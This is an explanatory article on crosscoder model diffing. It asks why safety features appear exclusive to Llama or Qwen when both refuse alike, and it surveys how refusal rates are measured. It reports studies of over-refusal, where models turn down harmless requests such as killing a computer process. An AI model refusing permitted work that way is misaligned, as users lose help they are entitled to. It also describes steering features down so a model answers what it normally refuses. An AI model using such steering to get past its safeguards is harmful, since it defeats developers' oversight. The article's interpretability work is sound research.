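# Why a safety feature can appear exclusive to one language model when both models refuse: distributed implementations and the limits of feature diffing

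## How a feature diff compares two language models

Feature diffing compares two language models by their internal activity. It breaks that activity into interpretable components, called features, and sorts them into those that help describe both models and those that help describe only one. It is a kind of model diffing, named after the "diff" tools programmers use to list the changes between two versions of a program. Ordinary safety tests find only the behaviour that a tester thought to look for, whereas a diff might reveal a difference that nobody suspected. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) make this case for the method in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They were the first to apply its main tool, the crosscoder, to models with different architectures.

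Researchers call a feature exclusive when it helps describe only one of the two models. The label is easy to understand when only one model behaves a certain way, but harder to understand when the feature responds to violence or hacking and both models refuse to help with either.

### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At every token, each layer works on a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers are the model's activations, and together they form a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes two updates and adds them:

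$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention update} + \text{MLP update}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each token separately. At any layer, the residual stream is the running total of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A feature diff typically takes its activations from the residual stream at one middle layer of each model.

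Single numbers in these vectors rarely mean much by themselves, because the arithmetic of the residual stream does not favour any axis over another. In two separately trained models, the seventeenth number in one has no particular relation to the seventeenth in the other. Researchers therefore look for directions that correspond to concepts. If a concept such as violence has a direction in activation space, projecting an activation onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of the direction should push the model's output towards the concept. This linear picture is an approximation. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes quantities that vary along curved surfaces and concepts that span several dimensions.

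A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, and a model may well track more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit the extra concepts in by using directions that overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours in two dimensions. Suppose the three directions lie 120 degrees apart, with red at (1, 0), green at (−0.5, 0.87) and blue at (−0.5, −0.87). When only red is present, the activation is (1, 0). It projects onto red at 1 and onto green and blue at −0.5, so a rule that discards negative readings leaves only red. When red and green are both present, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), which gives half-strength red, half-strength green and no blue. When all three are present, they cancel and the activation is zero. Sharing the space therefore works as long as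 few concepts are active at once.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks that arranged their features in triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Units that respond to several unrelated concepts are common in these models, but Barez and colleagues point out that such units can arise even when there are enough dimensions for each feature to have its own.

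### Sparse autoencoders

If an activation is the sum of a few directions from a large stock, it should be possible to work backwards and recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that attempts this. Write $a(x)$ for the model's activation at a token $x$ in its context. An encoder first computes a score for every feature:

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

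The function $\sigma$ sets negative scores to zero, and in some versions small positive ones as well, so that only a few features stay active. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions $d_i$ of the active features, each multiplied by its score:

$$\hat a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to make the squared error $\lVert a(x) - \hat a(x)\rVert^2$ small while keeping few features active. The full set of features is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions.

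A person or another language model names each feature only after this procedure, by reading the passages on which the feature is most active and writing a label such as "violence". The label is an interpretation of those passages, and it may be broader or narrower than what the feature responds to.

An L1 penalty and BatchTopK are two common ways to keep the number of active features small. The L1 penalty adds a term to the training loss proportional to the sum of the feature activations, which drives weakly useful ones to zero. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest feature activations in a batch of $n$ tokens and sets the rest to zero. Each token therefore has $k$ active features on average, though some have more and others fewer. In a feature diff, the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look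 exclusive to one model, which is why *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a recent crosscoder study, uses BatchTopK.

### From one model to two

Two separate autoencoders, one for each model, would produce two dictionaries with no given correspondence between their entries. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed learning a single dictionary instead. Both models read the same text. The crosscoder takes the activations of model A and model B at matching tokens and encodes them together:

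$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W^A_{\text{enc}}\,a^A(x) + W^B_{\text{enc}}\,a^B(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\right)$$

It then reconstructs each model with a decoder of its own:

$$\hat a^A(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^A + b^A \qquad\qquad \hat a^B(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^B + b^B$$

Training minimises the sum of the two squared errors, again with few features active. A comment under Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024) describes this more simply as training a sparse autoencoder on the two activation vectors joined end to end.

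The activation $f_i(x)$ has no superscript because feature $i$ has one activation on each token, which multiplies both $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. The two directions can differ in length, and in number of coordinates if the models have different widths. They count as one feature only because they share a pattern of activation over the text. A concept that both models represent, but that is active on different tokens in each, therefore does not fit neatly into a single entry. The encoder reads both models at once, so an active feature does not by itself show which model's activations triggered it, and the evidence for assigning a feature to a model has to come from the decoder.

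### The relative decoder norm

The usual measure is the share of a feature's total decoder length that belongs to one model:

$$R_i^A = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert + \lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

If a feature's direction has length 0.9 for model A and 0.1 for model B, its relative decoder norm for A is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. Equal lengths give 0.5. Researchers treat a feature with that value as shared, and one with a value near 0 or 1 as exclusive to one model.

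A feature with a value of 0.9 still contributes to the reconstruction of model B. Whenever its activation is 10, it adds a vector of length 9 to the reconstruction of A and one of length 1 to that of B. Strict exclusivity would require the second length to be zero, which Jiralerspong and Bricken report practically never happens in a standard crosscoder. When they compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the 500 features most heavily weighted towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) stresses that nothing in standard training enforces exclusivity, so researchers have to choose a cut-off afterwards. Jiralerspong and Bricken's variant, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, removes that choice by reserving part of the dictionary for each model in advance.

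Cut-offs from different papers are not directly comparable. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) divides the difference between the two lengths by the larger one and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. Under that formula, lengths of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 0.94. The paper's threshold of 0.9 for an exclusive feature corresponds to a share of 0.83 under the formula above.

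Both versions compare only the lengths of the two directions, so directions of equal length score 0.5 wherever they point. For closely related models, the angle between $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ can serve as a separate check, but the raw angle is meaningless when the models' coordinates are unrelated.

### The first diffs

Crosscoder diffing was first used to compare closely related models. A base model is trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token. Its developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, to answer users as an assistant, which produces a chat model. Fine-tuning provides much of what makes a chat model useful or safe, including most of its tendency to refuse, or decline, requests it has learned to treat as harmful or improper. Comparing a base model with its own chat version is therefore a natural way to look for what fine-tuning changed.

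Lindsey and colleagues compared Anthropic's chat model Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, using a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm: those exclusive to the base model, those exclusive to the chat model, and a very large shared group. Each model had 4,000 to 5,000 exclusive features, about 0.5% of the dictionary. Almost all the shared features pointed the same way in both models, which suggests that they represented the same concept in each. But a few thousand shared features had directions that were nearly unrelated or even opposed, and the researchers suspected that the chat model was using a concept from the base model in a new way.

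They described all this as preliminary, and they could not immediately make sense of most of the exclusive features. Kissane and colleagues did find the same three groups when they repeated the exercise on Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B, using a crosscoder with 16,384 features. About 225 features were specific to the chat model and 60 to the base model. The crosscoder accounted for roughly 77 per cent of the variance in the activations, so its dictionary did not capture a fair amount of what went on inside the two models.

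Minder and colleagues later traced much of the apparent division between shared and model-specific features in these early results to the L1 penalty that both teams had used.

### Steering and ablation

A label and a norm describe when a feature is active and whose activations it helps reconstruct. Neither establishes that the feature influences what a model writes. To test that, researchers intervene in the computation. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard operations for a direction $r$ of length 1 and an activation $a$:

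$$\text{steering: } a' = a + \alpha r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } a' = a - (a \cdot r)\,r$$

Steering adds $\alpha r$ to the activation $a$, so a negative $\alpha$ subtracts the direction. Ablation removes the component of $a$ along $r$. If $a$ is (3, 4) and $r$ is (1, 0), steering with $\alpha = 2$ gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4). The direction $r$ can come from a crosscoder feature or from a simpler method. For refusal, the usual method is to subtract the average activation on harmless requests from the average activation on requests the model should decline.

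In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, for example, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature connected with copyright refusals. Steering it upwards made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Steering it downwards made the model answer requests it would normally refuse, but it usually invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work.

Such a result is good evidence that the direction can influence refusal. It is much weaker evidence about how the model normally refuses, because strong steering can act through pathways that ordinary prompts do not use, and other directions may also produce refusal. Ablation helps check for these other directions. If the behaviour survives the removal of a feature, Barez and colleagues think it most likely that other features express the same concept.

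### Three meanings of "exclusive"

The word "exclusive" can refer to three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that, in this crosscoder, the feature helps reconstruct model A's activations and contributes little or nothing to reconstructing model B's. Anyone with the decoder weights can check this, but it applies only to one trained crosscoder. Another training run on the same two models may produce a different list of exclusive features.

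Saying that model B lacks the concept is a much larger claim. Model B may represent violence through a combination of other features in the dictionary, or in the part of its activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. Jiralerspong and Bricken reject the larger claim for their own findings. They assigned a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party to Qwen alone, but they say this does not make Llama unaware of the concept. They claim instead that Qwen has a direction for it with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Decoder lengths alone don't establish this, so it needs a separate test. Barez and colleagues are even more cautious and advise treating every supposedly exclusive feature as a hypothesis.

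The claim that model B lacks the behaviour is about what the model writes, so it can be tested by giving both models the same prompts and comparing their answers. A model can represent a concept without acting on it, as when it represents a party's official position but never repeats it. A model could also refuse to help with an assault without any separate representation of violence, if a more general response to harmful requests covers the case. Two models can therefore both refuse violent requests even if a diff assigns a violence feature to only one of them. Their refusals would contradict the diff only if "exclusive" meant that the other model does not refuse.

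## The Llama and Qwen comparison: safety features on one side, refusals on both

The main comparison in Jiralerspong and Bricken's February 2026 study was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Earlier work on censorship in a Chinese model had led them to expect political differences, and they found some. But the diff also assigned several hundred features for violence, hacking, sexual content and similar subjects to one model only. Both models refused requests on these subjects in much the same way, and there was no obvious reason for either to have features the other lacked.

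### A dictionary with reserved places

Ordinary crosscoders are biased towards shared features because a shared feature lowers the reconstruction error of both models, while an exclusive feature takes up the same space in the dictionary but helps with only one. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that the exclusive features that emerge tend to be active on many tokens and mix several concepts, which makes them hard to interpret.

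The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) eases this competition by fixing the division in advance. Before training, Jiralerspong and Bricken split the dictionary into a set $E_A$ of features for model A, a set $E_B$ for model B, and a shared set $S$. A feature in $E_A$ reads only A's activations and helps rebuild only those, so its direction for B is zero. The two reconstructions become:

$$\hat a^A = \sum_{i \in E_A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^A + b^A \qquad\qquad \hat a^B = \sum_{i \in E_B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^B + b^B$$

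Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a^A - \hat a^A\rVert^2 + \lVert a^B - \hat a^B\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The auxiliary term, with a weight $\alpha$ of 0.03, is meant to revive dead features, which are those that have been inactive for 10 million consecutive tokens. It trains a selection of them to predict the error the active features leave. The DFC uses BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty, so the artefact that Minder and colleagues traced in the early diffs is not an obvious cause here.

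A feature in $E_A$ has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1 for model A, whatever concept it learns. In an ordinary crosscoder this norm is measured after training, but in a DFC it is fixed by the feature's assignment to $E_A$. Training determines only which concepts the features in $E_A$ and $E_B$ learn. The loss doesn't prevent both sets from learning the same concept, although representing it twice uses more of the limited number of features that can be active.

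For Llama and Qwen, the dictionary had 131,072 features, with 5% reserved for each model and an average of $k = 200$ active at a time. Jiralerspong and Bricken collected 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers. The two models split words into tokens differently, so an algorithm matched positions in the text. Half the text came from web pages and half from conversations between people and chatbots. The DFC explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, the same as an ordinary crosscoder.

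In a synthetic test with known answers, the DFC recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, but it also labelled more shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken thought this tradeoff was worthwhile for safety work, since researchers can discard a false alarm after a further check but may never learn of a difference that the diff missed.

### From 13,000 reserved places to 602 flagged features

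Each model's partition held about 6,553 features, too many to read by hand, so Jiralerspong and Bricken used another language model, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, for most of the sorting. Claude wrote a short explanation of each feature based on the ten passages that most activated it. In a second query, Claude used the explanation to identify those ten passages in a mix with ten random ones. A feature counted as interpretable if Claude classified at least 80% of the twenty passages correctly.

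Claude also judged whether each feature related to harmful or otherwise concerning content. That left 251 features in Qwen's partition and 351 in Llama's.

| Stage | Qwen-exclusive | Llama-exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Places reserved | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Not dead and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as important | 251 | 351 |

Nearly all the flagged features concern subjects that any chat model's developer would worry about:

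| Category | Qwen-exclusive | Llama-exclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 (23.9%) | 96 (27.4%) |
| Cybersecurity and hacking | 51 (20.3%) | 35 (10.0%) |
| Sexual and adult content | 46 (18.3%) | 141 (40.2%) |
| Drugs and controlled substances | 22 (8.8%) | 14 (4.0%) |
| Medical misinformation | 16 (6.4%) | 10 (2.8%) |
| Hate speech and discrimination | 14 (5.6%) | 22 (6.3%) |
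| Psychological manipulation | 7 (2.8%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Other safety or harmful content | 30 (12.0%) | 16 (4.6%) |
| All remaining categories | 5 (2.0%) | 10 (2.8%) |

The filter largely explains the contents of the list. Claude was instructed to flag features about violence, sexual content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), medical misinformation and discrimination, among other things, and the flagged features cover those subjects. The 602 flagged features make up about 6.5% of the interpretable features in the two partitions. Without a matching figure for the roughly 118,000 shared features, that percentage cannot show that safety concepts are more likely than others to be exclusive.

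Other features in the same partitions suggest that they may not be. Jiralerspong and Bricken printed a random sample of features that received the top score for exclusivity on a separate test. Llama's included descriptions of hiking trails and of severe winter weather. Qwen's included leap-year calculations, instructions for installing software on Ubuntu, and the vocabulary of Django, a toolkit for building websites. It is hard to believe that Llama has learned nothing about leap years, or Qwen about snowstorms. The puzzle therefore extends beyond safety. At least part of the explanation probably lies in how crosscoders divide up activations, or in how any two separately trained models differ, rather than in how Meta and Alibaba trained their models to refuse.

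The labels also don't show that these features contribute to refusals, since a violence feature may be active on news reports and novels too. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report steering the features to test whether they affect refusals.

### Duplicates and one-sided concerns

In an appendix, Jiralerspong and Bricken describe two patterns they could not explain. One is that similar features appear in both models' partitions. Qwen's partition has a feature for descriptions of hacking techniques and software vulnerabilities, while Llama's has one for instructions on exploiting vulnerabilities and bypassing security systems. Qwen's also has a feature for violent confrontations between people, and Llama's has one for physical violence and assault. They list similar pairs for sexually explicit text, unreliable medical advice, psychological manipulation and jailbreaks.

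The features in each pair are similar but not identical. For example, Qwen's manipulation feature centres on charm and deception, while Llama's centres on coercion. The DFC may have failed to match one concept across the models, or it may have correctly separated two overlapping concepts. The explanations are too short to tell which, and the table of pairs doesn't show how similar the features' activations are.

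In the other pattern, a universal concern seems to appear in only one partition. Qwen's examples are instructions for making explosives or dangerous chemicals, discussions of self-harm, and cryptocurrency fraud. Llama's are hate speech, environmental damage, and the protection of children from exploitation. Jiralerspong and Bricken found no counterparts in the other model's partition, though they say the shared set may contain some.

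Some of these examples are less one-sided than they look. Hate speech appears as a Llama example, but the category counts include 14 Qwen-exclusive features for hate speech and discrimination. Cryptocurrency fraud appears as a Qwen example, but Llama's partition has two features for financial fraud. Perhaps none of these features matched closely enough to count as shared, but then whether a concern is duplicated or one-sided depends on how narrowly someone reads the labels.

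### Similar refusals and a conjecture

Jiralerspong and Bricken prompted both models with content that should have activated these features, and both models showed similar refusal behaviour. They report this in one sentence, with no refusal rates or list of prompts. The result is enough to raise the question of why the features appear exclusive to one model, but it does not show how closely the models' refusals agree.

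They speculate that both models may produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A function that has a dedicated feature in one model might be spread over several features in the other, or arise through a different computational pathway. Suppose Qwen has one direction for instructions on making explosives, while Llama represents them through a combination of features for chemistry, weapons and step-by-step instructions. A diff could then assign the explosives feature to Qwen alone, even though Llama has all the information it needs to refuse.

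Jiralerspong and Bricken call this speculation, and they report no experiment that tests it. The conjecture would predict a concern found on one side only, but not a duplicated concern, because each model then has its own dedicated feature and there is no need to suppose that either spreads the concept out. For the duplicates, they suggest a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to match the two models' representations.

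*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which studies a rival method, describes many of the features in a DFC's reserved places as false positives that correspond to shared concepts. This is a passing judgement rather than a new experimental result, but it agrees with Jiralerspong and Bricken's own view that the duplicates may be false positives.

A further difficulty with the conjecture is that whether something looks dedicated or spread out can depend on the dictionary as well as on the model. Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, compared a small Qwen model with a version further trained to call external software tools. Steering one exclusive feature from a DFC raised the trained model's rate of correct tool choice by 65 percentage points. With an ordinary crosscoder on the same two models, the best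 gain was 70 points and required 33 features. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because two features from the ordinary crosscoder already gave a gain of 57.5 points and each test used only 40 prompts. Even so, the same ability in the same model could appear to depend on one feature or on dozens.

The same patterns appeared in a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, so the cause of the mismatch is not specific to Llama and Qwen. Claude flagged 276 features in the GPT-OSS partition and 185 in DeepSeek's. Features for violence, sexual content, hacking, manipulation, medical content and jailbreaks again appeared on both sides, and Jiralerspong and Bricken again report similar refusals.

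### Exclusive features that match a difference in behaviour

A few exclusive features look quite different, most clearly the one in Qwen's partition that Jiralerspong and Bricken call Chinese Communist Party (CCP) alignment. When asked about the significance of 4 June 1989, unsteered Qwen replied that it could not provide information on the topic. Steering the feature downwards made the model describe the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian deaths, while steering it upwards made it reply that the government's policies had aimed at social stability and national unity.

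They repeated the test on 30 questions about sensitive subjects in China and had Claude rate each answer from 1, for open discussion, to 5, for obvious propaganda. A smooth refusal scored 3. Steering upwards raised the ratings and steering downwards lowered them, while the answers stayed coherent. To rule out a general propaganda feature, they also asked about controversial topics in other countries, and the steered model began to talk about the Communist Party in those answers too.

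Claude's explanation of this feature mentions only text about human rights in China, political dissent and the persecution of activists. Nothing in it suggests censorship or support for the government. The name "CCP alignment" comes from how steering the feature changed the model's answers. The hundreds of safety features have the same kind of explanation but no comparable steering results to show what they do.

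Llama's partition contained a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is inherently superior to other countries. On another set of 30 prompts, steering this feature upwards made Llama's answers steadily more exceptionalist. At high enough strengths, the model described the United States when asked to describe China, India or Italy. Those answers required strengths of 4 to 10, where 1 corresponds to the feature's highest activation in the training data, so they show the direction's effect under extreme conditions and are weak evidence about ordinary use.

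Unsteered Llama gave fairly balanced answers about the United States. Jiralerspong and Bricken add in *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), an Anthropic post for general readers, that suppressing the feature had no notable effect. So there is evidence that steering along this direction can push Llama towards exceptionalism, but this is weaker than evidence that Llama normally behaves differently from Qwen.

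The copyright feature in GPT-OSS-20B does match a difference in the models' normal behavior. GPT-OSS often refuses requests for song lyrics or passages from novels, whereas the DeepSeek model readily attempts them. The steering effects described earlier held up across 30 requests of this kind and 30 harmless questions, though the answers to the copyright requests became much less coherent. When the feature was steered upward at a strength of 0.8, GPT-OSS reasoned that an explanation of photosynthesis might be protected by copyright, then concluded that it could give one.

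In each case, steering with the corresponding feature had almost no effect in the other model. How much this proves depends on how the researchers transferred the direction to that model. A DFC gives an exclusive feature a direction of length zero in the other model, so adding it there changes nothing by construction. Shportko and colleagues therefore treat that result as a check that their code works. In a more informative test, researchers first translate the direction with a stitching map trained separately from the crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken also ran such a test, and the CCP, exceptionalism and copyright features all received its highest exclusivity score. The features for hiking trails and leap years received the same score, so a high score alone cannot identify the features that matter for behaviour.

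The evidence that each political feature is exclusive to one model is stronger, because Jiralerspong and Bricken found no feature for CCP alignment in Llama's partition and none for American exceptionalism in Qwen's.

### How often the features came back

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen to test how much the results depended on a single training run. Three reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and differed only in their random starting point. The other two reserved 3% and 1%. A CCP feature appeared in all five, and an American exceptionalism feature appeared in four.

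Narrower features appeared less consistently across runs. Features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the "debt trap" debate about Chinese lending each appeared in two of the three runs with 5% partitions. Features for Falun Gong, the origins of COVID-19 and Native American history each appeared in one. Some of these may have merged into broader features in the other runs.

The five-out-of-five result also counts similar features, which need not be identical. In the run with 3% partitions, the matching feature covered the communist governments of both China and North Korea. In one of the 5% runs, the nearest explanation described authoritarian governments and political oppression in general, emphasizing communist regimes. Claude's explanation of the original feature was much more specific to China.

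An ordinary crosscoder found a similar feature for authoritarian regimes, but it ranked 1,898th among the features weighted towards Qwen. A researcher who looked only at the top 1,310, the number of features that the smallest DFC reserves for each model, would have missed it. The ordinary crosscoder produced no feature for American exceptionalism.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compare runs only for the political features, so it is unclear whether the violence and hacking features also return to the same partition each time. If a violence feature were exclusive to Qwen in one run and shared in the next, its exclusivity would be due more to the random starting point than to the models.

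### Representations and concepts

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that an exclusive direction has no direct linear counterpart in the other model. They do not claim that the other model lacks the concept, so one-sided features are consistent with similar refusals. But this does not explain the duplicates. If Llama and Qwen each have a direction for text about hacking, the two directions are natural candidates for counterparts. Both could be exclusive in this limited sense only if a linear map failed to carry one to the other. That is possible, but the table of duplicates does not show it.

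Their post for Anthropic describes the CCP feature as "absent" from the American models, which readers could easily take to mean that those models lack the concept. The post warns that the method is "not a silver bullet" and that only a small fraction of the features it finds may correspond to meaningful risks, but it does not mention the duplicated safety features or the similar refusals.

### Candidate explanations

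Several causes could produce an exclusive safety feature in one model even though both models refuse. More than one cause can apply, and the causes may differ between features.

- The models may refuse less similarly than a brief check suggests, for example on borderline requests.
- The training method may hide a concept in one model by shrinking its direction there. BatchTopK makes this less likely, but does not exclude it.
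- The DFC had about 13,000 reserved places to fill, whether or not the models differed in that many ways.
- The models, or the dictionary, may divide the same subject differently, with one broad feature on one side and several narrow ones on the other.
- Both models may represent the concept but activate it on different words or passages, so that a single shared feature fits neither well.
- The models may recognise harm, or settle on a refusal, at different depths, and a diff of the middle layers would catch them at different stages.
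- Refusal may depend on many directions and components in one model and on fewer in the other, as Jiralerspong and Bricken conjectured.

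## Whether the two models really refuse alike

The exclusive safety features are puzzling only if Llama and Qwen refuse the same requests. If they don't, some of the features may really be exclusive to one model. For example, if Qwen reliably refuses borderline requests about hacking and Llama often answers them, a hacking feature found only in Qwen could be part of the reason.

Jiralerspong and Bricken report that the models refuse similarly, but they don't list their prompts or refusal rates, or say how they decided that an answer was a refusal. Their copyright test was much more detailed, with Claude rating each answer from 1 (produced the text freely) to 5 (adamantly refused). They report no such scores for violence, hacking or sexual content.

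A difference in refusals could explain only some of the results. It would not explain the exclusive features for leap years and winter weather, or why similar hacking features appeared on both sides of the comparison.

### Equal rates and equal behaviour

Imagine a quick check in which model A refuses 48 of 50 harmful requests and model B refuses 46. The rates are 96% and 92%, which look much the same. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

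$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{50} + \frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{50}} \approx 0.047$$

The 95% interval is therefore 4 points plus or minus about 9, so model A might refuse anywhere from about 5 points less often than model B to 13 points more often. This formula is crude for rates so close to 100%, and a method better suited to them gives a wider interval, about −7 to +15 points.

Showing that two models refuse at equivalent rates takes more than failing to find a difference. Researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, say 5 percentage points, and then collect enough answers for the whole confidence interval to fit within that margin. Even if both models refused exactly 94% of the time, this would take about 175 requests.

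Suppose that each model refuses 46 of the 50 requests, but model A helps with four about hacking and model B with four about drugs. Both models refuse 92% of the requests, but they disagree on eight, so they agree only 84% of the time. Two models that refused 92% of requests independently of each other would agree slightly more often, 85.3% of the time. If ten of the requests were about hacking, model A refused six of them and model B refused all ten. A hacking feature exclusive to model B would then be quite plausible, even though the overall refusal rates are identical.

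A better comparison goes request by request. Let $r_A(x)$ and $r_B(x)$ be the probabilities that the two models refuse request $x$, and let $n$ be the number of requests. Two averages are useful:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \left[r_A(x) - r_B(x)\right] \qquad\qquad D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_x \left|r_A(x) - r_B(x)\right|$$

The first, $\Delta$, is the difference in overall refusal rates. The second, $D$, also counts differences that cancel out. If each model in the example always gives the same answer to the same request, $\Delta$ is 0 and $D$ is 0.16.

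Models usually choose their words partly at random, so they may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. If both models refuse a request half the time, single answers from each will disagree half the time even though the models behave identically. Estimating $D$ therefore takes several answers per request. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sampled 25 answers to each of 1,946 harmful or borderline requests and kept a request only if at least 80% of the answers clearly refused or at least 80% clearly complied. This filter gave clean examples for studying refusal inside a model. A comparison of two models should keep the requests this filter removes, because a small difference in caution is most likely to show up there.

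Real models don't always refuse the same requests. *FalseReject* (2025), a study of refusals of harmless requests, compares which requests seven models refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the requests that GPT-4.5 refused, while GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. The figures differ because GPT-4.5 refused about 15% more requests overall. Qwen2.5-32B's overlap with other models was above 80%, which suggests it mostly refused requests other models also refused.

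### Choosing the requests

Most chat models refuse blatantly harmful requests, so a test made up of such requests may not separate a cautious model from a permissive one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports refusal rates of 59.7% to 98.4% on harmful test sets, but only 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, an older test that includes many harmless requests resembling harmful ones. The harmless requests in FalseReject distinguished the models better than XSTest did, with refusal rates of 15.2% to 45.2%.

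Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests because they look harmful. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Two models could refuse every request for help with an assault and still differ on this one. A violence feature might then reflect how broadly a model applies the idea of violence. A test with only harmful requests would not reveal this difference.

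*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) measured false refusals in 16 models, including several generations of Llama and Qwen, that were asked to take on personas from different social groups. False refusals fell in the newer versions of both families but rose in Google's Gemma 2. The choice of model mattered more than its size. The study stopped at Qwen2.5, so it does not cover the Qwen3 model in the diff.

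The way a request is framed can matter just as much. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports how often models refused prompts about biological research under a baseline framing and four alternatives. Three of the models hardly ever refused at baseline:

| Model | Baseline | First alternative | Fourth alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0% | 15.0% | 31.1% |
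| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6% | 0.0% | 86.7% |

Each rate comes from 180 answers, and its 95% interval extends no more than about 7 points either way. The intervals are probably a little too narrow, because the researchers ran each prompt five times and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Even so, anyone who tested only the baseline would have thought the three models behaved the same. DeepSeek differed from the other two under the first alternative, and Nova Pro differed from the other two under the fourth.

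### What counts as a refusal

A model can turn down a harmful request without saying "I can't help with that", for example by asking what the user means, correcting a false premise, or giving only the harmless part of an answer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) sorts answers into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance. It counts evasive answers as refusals, and answers that comply but safely correct a harmful premise as safe compliance. Two models could therefore be equally safe on a subject but have quite different refusal rates. They could also refuse equally often for different reasons, with one citing the law and the other the risk of injury.

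The scoring method also introduces errors. For *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, three researchers labelled a model's answers to the 450 XSTest prompts by hand. WildGuard, a model trained to classify such answers, matched their consensus on 96.3% of them, and a search for stock refusal phrases matched it on 90.0%. At a 10% error rate, about five of 50 answers would be mislabelled, which is more than the two-answer gap in the first example above.

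Some apparent refusals come from a filter run by the provider rather than from the model. In the door-in-the-face study, such a filter stopped 794 of 7,664 prompts sent to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 790. About half the apparent refusals therefore had no counterpart in the model's activations. This is a problem for comparisons made through a company's online service, but less of a concern for Llama and Qwen, which researchers can run on their own machines.

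### Refusals by subject

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) measured how often language models failed to comply with requests in 14 categories of harm. The models included both of those in the diff, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and Qwen was tested with and without a written reasoning step. Across all the models, the non-compliance rate was about 95% for violent crimes, 92% for sex-related crimes and 91% for suicide and self-harm, but 47% for specialised advice.

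Those averages cannot show how Llama and Qwen compare, but they do show where the two could differ most. Nearly every model refuses requests about violent crime, so their refusal rates there can't be far apart. They could differ much more on specialised advice, and the diff did find medical features on both sides. The study has about 199 scored answers per model, or around 14 per category on average, so one answer moves a category's rate by about 7 percentage points. A sample this size can reveal a large difference between the two models but not a small one.

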